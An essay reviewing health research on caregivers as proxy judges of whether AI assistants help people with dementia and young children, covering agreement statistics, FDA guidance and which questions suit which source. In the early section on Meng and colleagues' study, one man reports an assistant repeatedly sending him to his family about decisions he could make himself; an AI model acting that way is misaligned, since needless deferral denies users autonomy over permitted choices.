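# Family members and caregivers as judges of AI help given to vulnerable people

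## What a caregiver is being asked to judge

Proxy reporting means asking one person how another is doing. Health researchers have relied on it for decades because illness, age or impairment stops some patients from answering for themselves. The same need now arises with AI assistants, software that gives reminders and answers questions in ordinary language. When an assistant helps a young child, a person with dementia or someone gravely ill, that person (the recipient) often cannot say afterwards whether the help was any good. A caregiver, meaning a relative or paid worker who regularly looks after the recipient, is then asked instead. The usual question is some version of "did it help?", which is a poor question because it combines several matters, and the caregiver's answer is much more reliable on some than on others.

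### One reminder, three questions

In an invented case, a woman with moderate dementia has a voice assistant in her kitchen that reminds her about her tablets and meals and answers her questions about her health. Her daughter visits most evenings, and after a month the clinic asks the daughter to review the assistant. One morning that month, the mother could not remember taking her blood-pressure tablet and asked whether to take another. The assistant told her not to and to ring her daughter.

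The caregiver is being asked to judge whether that advice was correct and whether it reached the mother and stopped her from taking a tablet she would otherwise have taken. The caregiver is also being asked how the mother experienced the advice, such as whether she felt reassured, confused or ordered about.

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 older people with cognitive impairment used generative AI. One man said an assistant prompted him, step by step, to recall where he had put his medicine. Another handed his phone to his daughter because the assistant had told him not to decide by himself.

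Correctness is a medical question that a pharmacist with the prescription can settle. The daughter may know facts that matter, such as a dose the doctor changed last week, but being a daughter doesn't qualify her to judge the pharmacology. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, divided the judging this way when they compared AI answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Thirty-six caregivers ranked the answers on empathy, on whether they addressed the family's concerns, and on how easy they were to understand and act on. Eight clinicians audited the same answers for safety.

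Correct advice can still fail to help anyone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did. Part of the gap arose because users left out needed information, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also failed to carry correct suggestions into their final answers. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, so the percentages probably do not describe current systems,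 but a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy still need to be measured separately. Advice can fail at more points for a woman with moderate dementia, who must hear it, understand it and still remember it when she gets to the tablet box.

The daughter's account is most valuable on whether the help reached her mother, because another person can see or check outcomes such as an empty compartment in the box or an untouched lunch. Her evidence is still incomplete. She is not in the kitchen at eight in the morning, and to say that the assistant *changed* anything, she has to compare this month with her memory of earlier ones. She may also have done part of the work herself, in which case she is partly judging her own help. One caregiver told Meng and colleagues that the family did the clicking and the man they looked after just followed.

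The daughter can judge how her mother experienced the reminder only from outward signs. In a study by Meng and colleagues, caregivers spoke for 14 of the 45 people, and the researchers removed or requalified any statement about feelings that went beyond what the caregiver could have observed. "She just does whatever she's told," one caregiver said of a woman who showed no sign of finding the system troublesome. The researchers counted that as an observation of behaviour and drew no conclusion about what she felt. Their caution seems right, because participants who could speak for themselves had complaints that might not show in someone's expression. One man with mild impairment said that an assistant kept sending him to his family about things he could decide himself, and that he was an adult with his own dignity.

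Paid caregivers seem aware of this boundary. According to *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, care workers hesitated more over whether a person felt safe than over whether the person was safe.

A mother could get correct advice from an AI, follow it and still resent it. If her daughter then tells the clinic "yes, it helped", the clinic can't tell whether she means that the advice was correct, that her mother followed it, or that her mother was happy with it.

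### Kinds of report

Outcome researchers classify reports by who gives them and how much interpretation they contain. *The use of proxies and proxy-reported measures* (Roydhouse, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) collects the main definitions for a task force of the International Society for Quality of Life Research. A self-report is the recipient's own answer, with nobody else interpreting it. A proxy report is someone else's answer on the recipient's behalf. An observer report covers only visible events and behaviour, and a clinician report rests on professional judgement.

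The mother's comment "it nags me" is a self-report. Her daughter's comment "she feels nagged" is a proxy report, while the daughter's comment "she switched it off twice on Tuesday" is an observer report. A nurse's opinion that the mother is managing her tablets better is a clinician report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency reserve "proxy" for someone who answers as if they were the patient (the proxy-patient perspective). Many studies ask instead for the proxy's own opinion (the proxy-proxy perspective), and some do not record which they asked for. *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the task force compared 39 guidance documents and questionnaires and found no consistent definition of a proxy outside the regulators' own documents, and no consistent distinction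 between proxy and observer. The FDA's guidance on children illustrates where that distinction should fall, since an adult can observe a child's pain-related behaviour but not the intensity of the pain.

Regulators discourage proxy reports on anything only the patient can know. Lapin and colleagues object that following this guidance strictly would profoundly affect the assessment of quality of life in people who cannot self-report, and would imply that several well-developed dementia questionnaires are invalid. The objection is fair, but it does not improve a daughter's access to her mother's feelings.

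Roydhouse and colleagues reviewed 880 studies of adults, published up to February 2018, that used proxies. Dementia was the most common setting, at 30%. In 54% of the studies the proxy was a family member, and in 19% the researchers didn't state the proxy's relationship to the patient. Of the 527 questionnaires used, 46% were originally written for patients to fill in about themselves. Just over half of the studies gave the same questionnaire to a patient and a proxy, and 77% of those did so to see how well the two agreed.

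Agreement studies compare a proxy's answers with the patient's own, so they exclude patients who cannot answer for themselves, for whom proxies matter most. *Exploring the views of being a proxy* explicitly warns that these comparisons may not extend to people who are unable to self-report at all. Nearly all the evidence on how accurately proxies judge inner states has this weakness, which gets worse as the patient's impairment increases.

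### Three statistics

In agreement studies, researchers ask one recipient and one caregiver, together called a dyad, about the same thing. Three statistics recur in the results, and small made-up numbers can illustrate each one.

The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Researchers can use it to compare results from different scales. If mothers rate an assistant 70 out of 100 on average, daughters rate it 60, and the standard deviation is 20 points, the standardised mean difference is 0.5.

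The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how closely two raters match person by person. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually call anything below 0.5 poor. Suppose three mothers give scores of 40, 60 and 80, while their daughters give 80, 60 and 40. The averages are identical, so the standardised mean difference is zero, but the ICC is negative because the daughters rank their mothers in reverse order. Reporting only averages can hide this disagreement.

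Kappa similarly measures agreement on categories, after removing the agreement expected by chance. For example, a mother and daughter might each sort 100 reminders into welcome and unwelcome. If they agree on 80 and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.6, because they agreed on 30 more than expected out of a possible 50 more.

*Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013) followed 175 pairs of people with dementia and their caregivers for a year. When both rated the patient's health on a single scale from 0 to 100, the ICC, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.18 at the start, 0.22 at six months and 0.42 at twelve. It stayed near 0.5 on a questionnaire with more concrete items, such as mobility and self-care. Raters can disagree even about checkable facts. In the study by Kang and colleagues, two reviewers classifying whether the references in AI answers were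 genuine reached a kappa of 0.70 before they discussed their differences.

### Advice to the recipient and advice to the caregiver

So far the assistant has been talking to the mother. Suppose instead that the daughter asks, "My mother may have taken her tablet twice. What should I do?" The daughter is now the user, and nobody is better placed to judge whether the answer was clear to her or calmed her down, because she is giving a self-report. But she is still a proxy when she judges whether the answer helped her mother.

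The assistant's only information about the mother comes from the daughter's description. If the daughter has misread her mother's condition, the advice will probably reflect that mistake, and the daughter is unlikely to catch it when she reviews the advice.

Much of the AI research that involves caregivers concerns advice to the caregiver. Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, surveyed 1,300 US caregivers in late 2025. Of the 487 who had used a chatbot, a quarter had used one for caregiving, most often to look for information. Monin and colleagues write that existing research on caregivers' use has concentrated on chatbots designed for caregiving, the quality of answers to caregiving questions, and small qualitative studies of caregivers' views. Ni, Park and colleagues (2026), in *One Question, Four Voices*,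 for instance, compared how other caregivers, physicians and two AI systems replied to 85 questions from an online forum for Alzheimer's caregivers. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, compared five chatbots' answers to 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency. The parents interviewed for *Is it a Reliable Guide* said they turned to AI when a child fell ill, often before contacting a professional.

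Some studies do treat the recipient of care as the user. Of the 35 studies of language models in dementia reviewed in *Large Language Models in Dementia Assessment and Management* (Mehta, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), ten were aimed at people living with dementia, 22 at researchers and 20 at clinicians, with some serving several groups. In most studies where caregivers judge AI help, however, the help is given to them rather than to the person they care for. In the hypospadias study, for example, caregivers ranked answers for empathy towards a worried parent, so a high rank is not evidence of how the boys felt.

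### Why a gap does not show who is wrong

Suppose the clinic asks the mother and daughter how the mother feels about the assistant. The mother gives it eight out of ten, and the daughter thinks five is more accurate. The mother may have forgotten the mornings when it upset her, the daughter may be tired of it herself, or each may be accurately describing what she has seen. The three-point gap doesn't show which explanation is right, and the clinic can't check the mother's feelings as it could check her medication use by counting the pills left in her pill box.

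The same problem appears in care-home research. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* does not recommend treating staff or relatives as more or less accurate than residents. Residents may overrate their quality of life, while proxies may give too much weight to abilities such as washing and dressing, which can matter little to the resident. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, add that in advanced dementia there may be no self-report to compare with the proxy's report, which makes agreement between the two a doubtful main test of a proxy's quality.

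One school of thought attributes the gap between proxies' and recipients' ratings to proxy error. Its proponents argue that quality of life is subjective, so the person living it has access to it that nobody else has. In studies of dementia, stroke and intellectual disability, proxies also consistently score quality of life lower than recipients do, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. The strongest evidence is that proxy ratings vary with facts about the proxy. In the study by Arons and colleagues, caregivers who rated their own health higher also tended to rate the patient's higher, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43, and financially better-off caregivers gave lower ratings. If a rating depends partly on the caregiver's own health or finances, some of it does not reflect the patient's quality of life.

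The caregiver characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings, and the correlation with the caregiver's own health disappeared on the more concrete questionnaire. Part of the correlation could also be accurate reporting, because people who share a household share some of what makes life better or worse.

The rival school holds that each party supplies different information. It is strongest in child mental health, where reports from parents, teachers and young people correlate at only 0.28 on average. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, describe the Operations Triad Model, which separates informative disagreement from disagreement caused by measurement error or rater bias. When a parent reports disruptive behaviour and a teacher does not, researchers observing the child tend to see disruption with the parent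 and none with other adults. Both reports are then accurate, and averaging them would hide the difference. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* extends the idea to family life, where parent and adolescent see the same exchange from different positions and neither view is simply the correct one.

Dementia research offers some support. *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* notes that patients tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare the patient with his or her former self. Because they use different standards, their ratings can differ without either being mistaken. But the framework claims only that some gaps are informative, and although researchers could observe the child in the parent–teacher case, they cannot observe whether a reminder felt like an order. Dementia also damages memory and insight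 in ways that adolescence does not, so applying findings about young people to the mother in the kitchen is an inference.

The two schools are partly answering different questions, as Arons and colleagues point out. If a proxy's rating is meant to substitute for the patient's own, the patient's rating is the standard and any departure from it is error. If the proxy's rating is meant to add to the patient's, for instance to inform a clinical decision, neither is the standard, and the proxy may even become the more valid source as dementia advances. The review *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* takes a compatible position. It calls self-report the gold standard for quality of life in dementia but describes proxy reports as complements, not substitutes.

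The clinic therefore has to decide how it will use the daughter's rating before it asks for it. If the mother can still answer, the daughter's five out of ten is additional information, and the three-point gap between their ratings is a reason to find out what happened on those mornings. If the mother can no longer answer, the clinic has to use the five in place of her rating, without knowing how large the error is.

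## Deciding which questions go to the recipient and which to the caregiver

Before the clinic asks the daughter how her mother feels about the assistant, it should find out whether the mother can answer for herself. People with mild or moderate dementia usually can. Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations*, reanalysed three dementia studies that used the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the two studies of people living at home, those with dementia fully completed 81% and 84% of their questionnaires, compared with 83% and 88% for the relatives and friends who answered about them. In the care-home study, residents fully completed 35%, while staff and relatives each completed 77%.

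A completed form is weak evidence that someone understood the questions, since they could have ticked "no problems" five times without reading. Answers are more convincing when they vary with things that ought to affect them, because random ticking would not produce that pattern. *Quality of Life Assessment in Older Adults with Dementia* (2021), a review of 19 studies with 6,279 people with dementia, found that depression, difficulty with daily tasks and taking many medicines commonly influenced how people rated their own quality of life.

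People do lose the ability to answer for themselves as dementia advances. Miranda-Castillo, Woods and Orrell (2013), in *The needs of people with dementia living at home*, tried to interview 152 people, and 27 of them could not understand the questions. On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking, those 27 scored 5.4 on average and the rest scored 20.1. Scores varied widely within both groups, so a clinic could not tell from a score of 10, say, whether someone could answer. Living in a care home does not show whether someone can answer either. Orrell, Hancock and colleagues (2008), in *The needs of people with dementia in care homes*, obtained answers from 149 residents. Despite moderately severe dementia, many could say which of their needs were met.

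Some people keep answering after their answers have become doubtful, which is harder to notice than when they stop answering. In the data that Hussain and colleagues analysed, people with dementia often reported that their usual activities had improved while measures of their functioning showed decline. *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients* reports that the gap between patients' and proxies' ratings widened as MMSE scores fell, even among patients who scored 20 or more. This suggests that no MMSE score is high enough for a clinic to ignore impairment, although the gap alone doesn't show that the patients were wrong.

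I would test capacity separately for each question. The mother may be able to say whether she likes the assistant's voice but not whether this month went better than last month.

A clinic could copy the check that interviewers used when asking for consent in the study by Miranda-Castillo and colleagues. They kept their sentences short, cut down distractions, and asked the person to repeat the information back and say how it applied to them.

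For children, the usual guide is age, but researchers disagree about the cutoff. According to *Psychometric evaluation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L in Ethiopian pediatric inpatients*, the user guide for the youth version of the EQ-5D recommends self-report from ages 8 to 15 and a proxy version from 4 to 7. Most other questionnaires also start self-report at eight. However, American studies of the Pediatric Quality of Life Inventory (PedsQL) found that children as young as five gave meaningful answers, particularly with simpler response formats and a parent's help. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* notes that translated versions have done less well, and that young children in Dutch and other samples answered related questions less consistently. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a recent review, accepts self-report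 from age five if the questionnaire suits the child's age. It seems reasonable for a reviewer to question children of eight and over directly, try simplified questions with those aged five to seven, and rely mostly on observation for younger children.

### Simpler formats to try before a proxy

The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance for companies that test drugs and medical devices, explains why some young children and some children with neurodevelopmental differences cannot complete ordinary questionnaires. They may not understand a scale from 0 to 10, a comparison such as "more" or "less", or a reference to a period of time. The FDA suggests scales with a few simple options or with pictures. It also says that a touch screen, a game or a computer that reads the questions aloud may help, and that younger children may need a trained interviewer.

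The FDA wrote this advice about children, but a woman with moderate dementia probably has trouble with the same things. To answer "Over the past month, how reassuring was the assistant, from 0 to 10?", she has to remember a month, average it and turn the result into a number. Someone could instead ask "Was that all right?" just after a reminder and show her a smiling, a neutral and an unhappy face to point at. Her answer covers only that reminder, so the clinic needs to ask on several days, at different times and after different kinds of message.

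The clinic should also use the same question format each time. The FDA warns that changing the period a question covers, for example from seven days to one, may in effect create a new measure. If in March the clinic asks about the past week and in April it asks about the last reminder, it can't treat a difference between the answers as a change in the mother's experience.

An answer can still be a self-report, rather than a proxy report, when someone helps the person give it. According to the FDA, a helper may read the question aloud or mark the form, provided that they don't interpret or intervene. For example, a daughter can read out "Do you mind it reminding you?", but if she adds "You like it really, don't you, Mum?", she has started to answer for her mother.

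For children, the FDA is stricter and wants them to complete questionnaires without caregivers' help where feasible, so that nobody influences their answers. This conflicts with the American finding that parental help makes young children's answers more usable. The Dutch study of 5- to 7-year-olds linked parent–child agreement to whether the parent was present. That is a reason for caution, since a parent and child in the same room may agree because one has heard the other's answers. A neutral helper avoids the problem, and if only the daughter is available, the clinic should at least record that she was there.

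It also helps to check afterwards what the person thought the question meant. Amien, Scott and Verstraete (2023) did this in *The validity and reliability of the interviewer-administered EQ-5D-Y-3L version*, a study of 388 South African children aged five to ten. An interviewer asked each child the questions, then went back over them to check whether the child had understood.

### The FDA's alternative to a proxy's guess

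Even if these formats fail, the FDA discourages asking the daughter how her mother feels. For patients who cannot give valid answers, it recommends that an observer report what the patient visibly does rather than answer as if they were the patient.

Itching is the main example. Only the patient knows how intense an itch is, so the FDA "strongly discourages" asking anyone else to rate it, but a parent can count how often a child scratches. In a trial with children of all ages, every child's parents could report scratching, and children who are able to could also rate their own itch.

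A small change in wording can determine whether the FDA accepts a question. Its sample questions allow asking a parent how often they saw the child holding their stomach in the last hour, or asking how frequently a patient did household chores in the past week. The FDA rejects asking a parent how severe the child's pain was, how tired the child was, or whether the child felt sad when in pain. By the same standard, a caregiver could be asked about an AI assistant, "How often did you see her walk away while it was talking?" but not "How annoyed does it make her?"

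The FDA suggests that researchers consider setting a minimum amount of regular contact between observer and patient, keep the same observer throughout where they can, and record who made each report. A daughter who visits in the evening could report on what she sees then, but not on an eight o'clock reminder given when she isn't there.

Counting behaviour has its own weakness, because the behaviour may not mean what it seems to. If the mother switches the assistant off, it may have irritated her, or she may have wanted to hear the television. In an invented FDA example about children aged two to five, a company uses parents' reports of behaviour only after earlier research has shown that the behaviour gives information about how often a symptom occurs.

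A clinic can do a small version of that research while the mother can still answer. For a few weeks, someone notes what she does after each reminder and asks her how she found it. If she tends to switch the assistant off on days when she says it bothered her, then switching it off will be stronger evidence that it bothers her once she can no longer explain why she does it. Her habits may change as the dementia advances, so the clinic will need to keep checking the link for as long as she can answer.

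The guidance is not binding even on the companies it addresses, and it does not cover a clinic reviewing a kitchen assistant. The clinic may still ask the daughter how she thinks her mother feels, but it should label the answer as an opinion and keep it separate from what she saw.

### Testing the rule in dementia

The FDA's position rests on a common rule of thumb that caregivers are better at judging what they can see than what the recipient feels. In *Convergent validity of EQ-5D with core outcomes in dementia*, Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues (2022) describe how this applies to the EQ-5D, where mobility, self-care and usual activities count as more observable than pain and anxiety or depression. Across the 30 studies in that review, proxies' answers matched the corresponding clinical measures more closely than patients' own answers did.

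Agreement between caregivers' ratings and clinical measures doesn't always show that the caregivers are accurate, because some of those measures, such as the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, also rely on a caregiver's answers. A daughter who overstates her mother's difficulties will overstate them on both forms, so the forms will still match.

We can test the rule separately by checking whether agreement with the recipient is highest on mobility, self-care and usual activities. The table gives the weighted kappas from the 2025 analysis by Hussain and colleagues. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

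| EQ-5D question | Relative or friend, all stages | Mild dementia | Moderate dementia | Severe dementia | Care-home staff, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Self-care | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Usual activities | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.20 |

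Mobility fits the rule, but "usual activities" does not. Relatives agreed with the person less on usual activities than on pain or even anxiety, although anyone in the house can see whether a person still cooks or gardens. In severe dementia, there was almost no agreement on anything except pain. These figures are imprecise, though, and the 0.61 for pain in particular shouldn't be relied on much.

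Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, found a similar order in 174 pairs of people with dementia and their caregivers. The people with dementia were 80 years old on average, with a mean MMSE score of 19.2. They rated their own health on the EQ-5D-5L, and their caregivers used it to give their own opinion of the person's health. The questionnaire offers five answers to each question, from no problems to extreme problems. Only nine pairs gave identical answers to all five questions. In this sample, agreement was highest on pain or discomfort, which is an inner state (weighted kappa 0.40), and lowest on usual activities, which are visible to others (0.23). Mobility, self-care and anxiety or depression fell between the two.

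In the same study, caregivers on average rated health lower than the people with dementia did (0.68 against 0.75 on the overall index), which is the usual pattern. But on individual questions, caregivers tended to report some problems when the person reported none, and milder problems when the person did report them. Caregivers also chose the middle answers about twice as often, most noticeably on mobility, self-care and usual activities. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that the caregivers may have been unsure.

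The limits of the scale and random error explain part of this pattern. A person who answers "no problems" is already at the top of the scale, so any caregiver who disagrees must give a worse rating. Random error would also pull ratings of people with severe problems towards the middle. But neither effect explains why caregivers chose middle answers so much more often than the people themselves. A real preference for the middle matters for a review because a daughter who is unsure may report mild annoyance whether her mother is furious or not annoyed at all.

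The word "usual" probably contributes to the poor result for usual activities. In the care-home study, 77% of residents reported no problems with usual activities and 63% of staff said the same about residents, while nearly half of relatives chose the worst possible answer. A resident whom nobody expects to cook can truthfully report no problems with her usual activities, and staff see the same routine, but relatives tend to compare her with how she used to be.

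On self-care, 67% of residents reported no problems, while 58% of relatives and 53% of staff chose the worst answer. The kappa between staff and residents was only 0.05. The residents were probably less accurate, because relatives and staff see them at different times and still gave similar answers about something as visible as washing and dressing. Low agreement on a visible matter can therefore come from the recipient's error, and it doesn't show that the caregiver judged badly.

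This limits how well agreement studies can test the rule. Feelings can't be checked against anything like the pill count, so the recipient's own answer remains the best evidence of them as long as she can give one. The main reason to ask caregivers about visible things is that they can see them, and the kappas give only patchy support for doing so. The kappas do support naming a specific activity in the question. The recipient and caregiver are less likely to apply different standards to "Does she still make her own tea?" than to "Is she managing her usual activities?"

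### Testing the rule with children

Child mental health has far more data. De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The validity of the multi-informant approach*, combined 341 studies in which at least two people, such as a parent, a teacher and the child, reported on the same child. Their reports correlated at 0.30 on outward problems such as aggression and at 0.25 on inward ones such as anxiety and sadness. The difference fits the rule, but it is small, and both correlations are low. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, summarizing the same meta-analysis, adds that informants from the same setting, such as a mother and father, agreed more than informants from different settings, such as a parent and a teacher.

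A more recent study, *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* (Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues, 2026), compares agreement on individual questions, using answers from 5,224 German children aged 11 to 17 and their parents. Each pair completed the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which asks whether 25 statements about the child are not true, somewhat true or certainly true. Keller and colleagues conclude that agreement seemed highest for observable behaviour and lowest for internal or evaluative traits.

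Whether their data support that depends on which kappa is used. They report the ordinary weighted kappa and an adjusted kappa, which corrects for how common each answer is and for one party choosing an answer more often than the other does.

| Statement about the child | Weighted kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Worries a lot | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Is often unhappy | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Has headaches, stomach aches or sickness | 0.42 | 0.52 |
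| Fights | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Steals | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Other children bully them | 0.41 | 0.78 |

In the adjusted figures, parents and children agree far more about fighting and stealing than about worry. In the weighted figures, they agree less about fighting than about anything else in the table, including unhappiness.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 parents and their children each say whether the child fights. In 90 pairs both say no, in five only the parent says yes, and in five only the child does. The adjusted kappa is 0.80, but no pair agrees that the child fights, and ordinary kappa is slightly below zero. Keller and colleagues likewise note of their own results that a high adjusted kappa may mean that both parties consistently deny a rare behaviour, not that both have seen it.

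The same problem arises when people review an assistant. Harmful or upsetting answers are probably rare, so a mother and daughter could agree about 95 reminders in 100 and still disagree about every one that went wrong. The clinic should look separately at the occasions when either of them reported a problem.

Quality-of-life studies in sick children give the rule little support. *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions* compared how children with chronic pain and their parents rated the child's quality of life on the PedsQL, which runs from 0 to 100. Parent and child scores were within 4.5 points of each other in 23% of pairs for physical health and in 21% for emotional, social and school life. Parents' and children's average scores were mostly close, but total scores within a family could differ by about 41 points in either direction.

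In a Swedish study of children with cancer, *The reliability of the health related quality of life questionnaire PedsQL 3.0*, parents gave lower average scores than children for pain, nausea and anxiety about procedures and treatment. The largest of these gaps was 12 points, for nausea. The averages for worry did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that parents can judge worry, because individual parents and children can disagree even when the averages are similar, and more parents than children answered.

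The direction of the gap also differs between groups. Parents of seriously ill children tend to report more impairment than the children do. In the German general-population sample, children reported more difficulties than their parents reported for them. Children's ratings of their own worry averaged 0.80 out of 2, while their parents' ratings averaged 0.32. A reviewer who assumes that caregivers always report more problems would misread a family in which the parents haven't noticed the child's worries.

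### Whether the person received the help they needed

Studies of unmet needs come closer than studies of quality of life to the clinic's question of whether the assistant helped. The Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly (CANE) is an interview covering 24 areas of life, including food, medication, company and psychological distress. For each area, the interviewer records whether the person has no need, a met need or an unmet need. A met need is a problem for which the person is getting suitable help, so the CANE records a judgement about the help received as well as the difficulty.

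Miranda-Castillo and colleagues asked people with dementia living at home, their family caregivers and professionals about the needs of the person with dementia. On average, the people with dementia reported 6.6 needs, of which 1.2 were unmet. Caregivers reported 10.1 needs, with 2.1 unmet, and professionals reported 10.0, with 2.6 unmet. People with dementia most often named psychological distress as an unmet need, while caregivers and professionals most often named daytime activities.

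In the 108 dyads where both answered, the person and the caregiver differed in ways that bear directly on an assistant.

| Area | Person: unmet need | Caregiver: unmet need | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime activities | 13% | 43% | 0.24 |
| Company | 10% | 31% | 0.42 |
| Medication | 2% | 5% | 0.44 |
| Information | 12% | 11% | 0.48 |
| Psychological distress | 19% | 30% | 0.59 |
| Mobility | 2% | 6% | 0.64 |

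The rule again holds only moderately well. Agreement on mobility is among the highest, but agreement on distress is higher than on medication or daytime activities.

People with dementia and their caregivers differed over whether the person needed help with medication, but hardly at all over whether the help was adequate. Half of the people with dementia reported no need for help with their medicines, while only 22% of caregivers said the same about them. A mother who believes she manages her own tablets may find every reminder unnecessary, while her daughter counts each one as help. If the clinic asks both of them "Does it help?", their answers will differ because they disagree about the mother's memory rather than about the assistant. Asking each of them beforehand whether the mother needs reminding would separate the two disagreements.

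Miranda-Castillo and colleagues describe agreement as good in every area they could assess, which seems generous. They divided each kappa by the highest value it could have reached, given how often each party reported a need. This raises the kappa for medication from 0.44 to 0.94, but it also adjusts away the caregivers' tendency to report more needs, which is what a reviewer wants to know about. The near-perfect agreement between professionals and caregivers is also less impressive than it looks, because the professionals made their ratings after hearing from both the person and the caregiver. Miranda-Castillo and colleagues suspect that the professionals gave more weight to the caregiver.

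In care homes, Orrell and colleagues found that family caregivers agreed with residents on 63% of ratings on average, while staff agreed with residents on 77%. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they are not comparable with the kappas above. Residents reported relatively more unmet needs for company, information and help with psychological distress, and the researchers warn that relying on staff or relatives alone may leave such needs unrecognised. Staff can also miss what matters to residents. *Addressing inequity in palliative care provision for older people living with multimorbidity* summarises a Dutch study of 141 nursing-home residents. The residents' most frequent unmet needs included accommodation and psychological distress, while nursing staff named physical health and behaviour.

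Researchers sometimes discard the recipient's answer even when they have it. In *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia*, a German study, ten people with dementia and their caregivers both completed the CANE needs assessment. The researchers kept the caregivers' answers because people with dementia often report far fewer needs. Ten cases will not have changed the results much, but discarding the recipient's answer is a mistake as a policy for any question about feelings. Researchers who do this assume without checking that the lower count is wrong, and they lose the only direct evidence of distress.

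Agreement between young psychiatric patients and their care providers is similarly uneven. In *Agreement between patients and mental healthcare providers on unmet care needs*, 64% of patients and 94% of providers reported an unmet need concerning mental health problems, with a kappa of 0.11. Kappa was 0.17 for information about diagnosis and treatment, and 0.66 for medication side effects. The high agreement on side effects seems odd at first, since only the patient can feel many of them. Providers are professionals, so these figures may not apply to relatives.

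One likely explanation is that patients complain about side effects and providers ask about them. People also mention pain, which relatives judged comparatively well in both dementia studies. If so, how well a caregiver knows an inner state depends partly on whether the recipient has talked about it. No study here tested that directly, but it suggests asking the daughter what her mother has said about the assistant.

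### Sorting the questions

The clinic has two more sources besides the mother and her daughter. One is the usage log, which records when the assistant gave reminders and what it and the mother said. The other is an expert, here a pharmacist with the prescription, who can check for wrong advice that even an observant caregiver may miss.

The table below sorts ten questions among these four sources. The sorting is an inference from health research, and no study has tested it on AI help. The table uses narrower questions in place of "Is she managing better?", which could cause the same confusion as "usual activities".

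If the mother can no longer answer questions in even the simplest format, the clinic should not simply put her three questions to her daughter. It can rely on what the daughter has seen and heard, and record the mother's feelings as unknown. If it also asks the daughter how she thinks her mother feels, it should take into account that proxies' ratings vary with caregiver burden as well as with the patient's condition.

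| Question | Who or what should answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant give the eight o'clock reminder, and did she reply? | Usage record | The daughter is not there at eight, and the log has the time. |
| How often did she ask about the same tablet twice within an hour? | Usage record | A count is more reliable than anyone's memory of a month. |
| Was it right to tell her not to take another tablet? | Expert | The answer depends on the drug, the dose and the prescription. |
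| Was the tablet compartment empty when you visited? | Caregiver | The daughter can see it, although an empty compartment does not prove that her mother swallowed the tablet. |
| Did she ring you when the assistant told her to? | Caregiver | The daughter would have taken the call. |
| Did you see her walk away from it, shout at it or switch it off? | Caregiver | This is visible behaviour, and the daughter does not have to guess at the feeling behind it. |
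| What has she said to you about it, in her own words? | Caregiver | The daughter can repeat a complaint more reliably than she can infer one. |
| What did it just tell you to do? | Recipient | Her reply shows whether she understood the message, which an observer could easily misjudge. |
| Was that all right, or did you mind it? | Recipient | Only she knows how the reminder felt, and she can point to a face if words are difficult. |
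| Do you want to keep it? | Recipient | People with dementia and their relatives often disagree about what help is needed, so her daughter's wish cannot stand in for hers. |

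## Choosing the caregiver and allowing for strain and self-interest

More than one person may be able to answer the questions meant for the caregiver. Suppose the mother has a care worker who helps her with breakfast and a nurse who calls once a week, as well as the daughter who comes in the evenings. For anything visible, the clinic should ask whoever was in the room. It should ask the care worker, rather than the daughter, whether the mother replied to the eight o'clock reminder.

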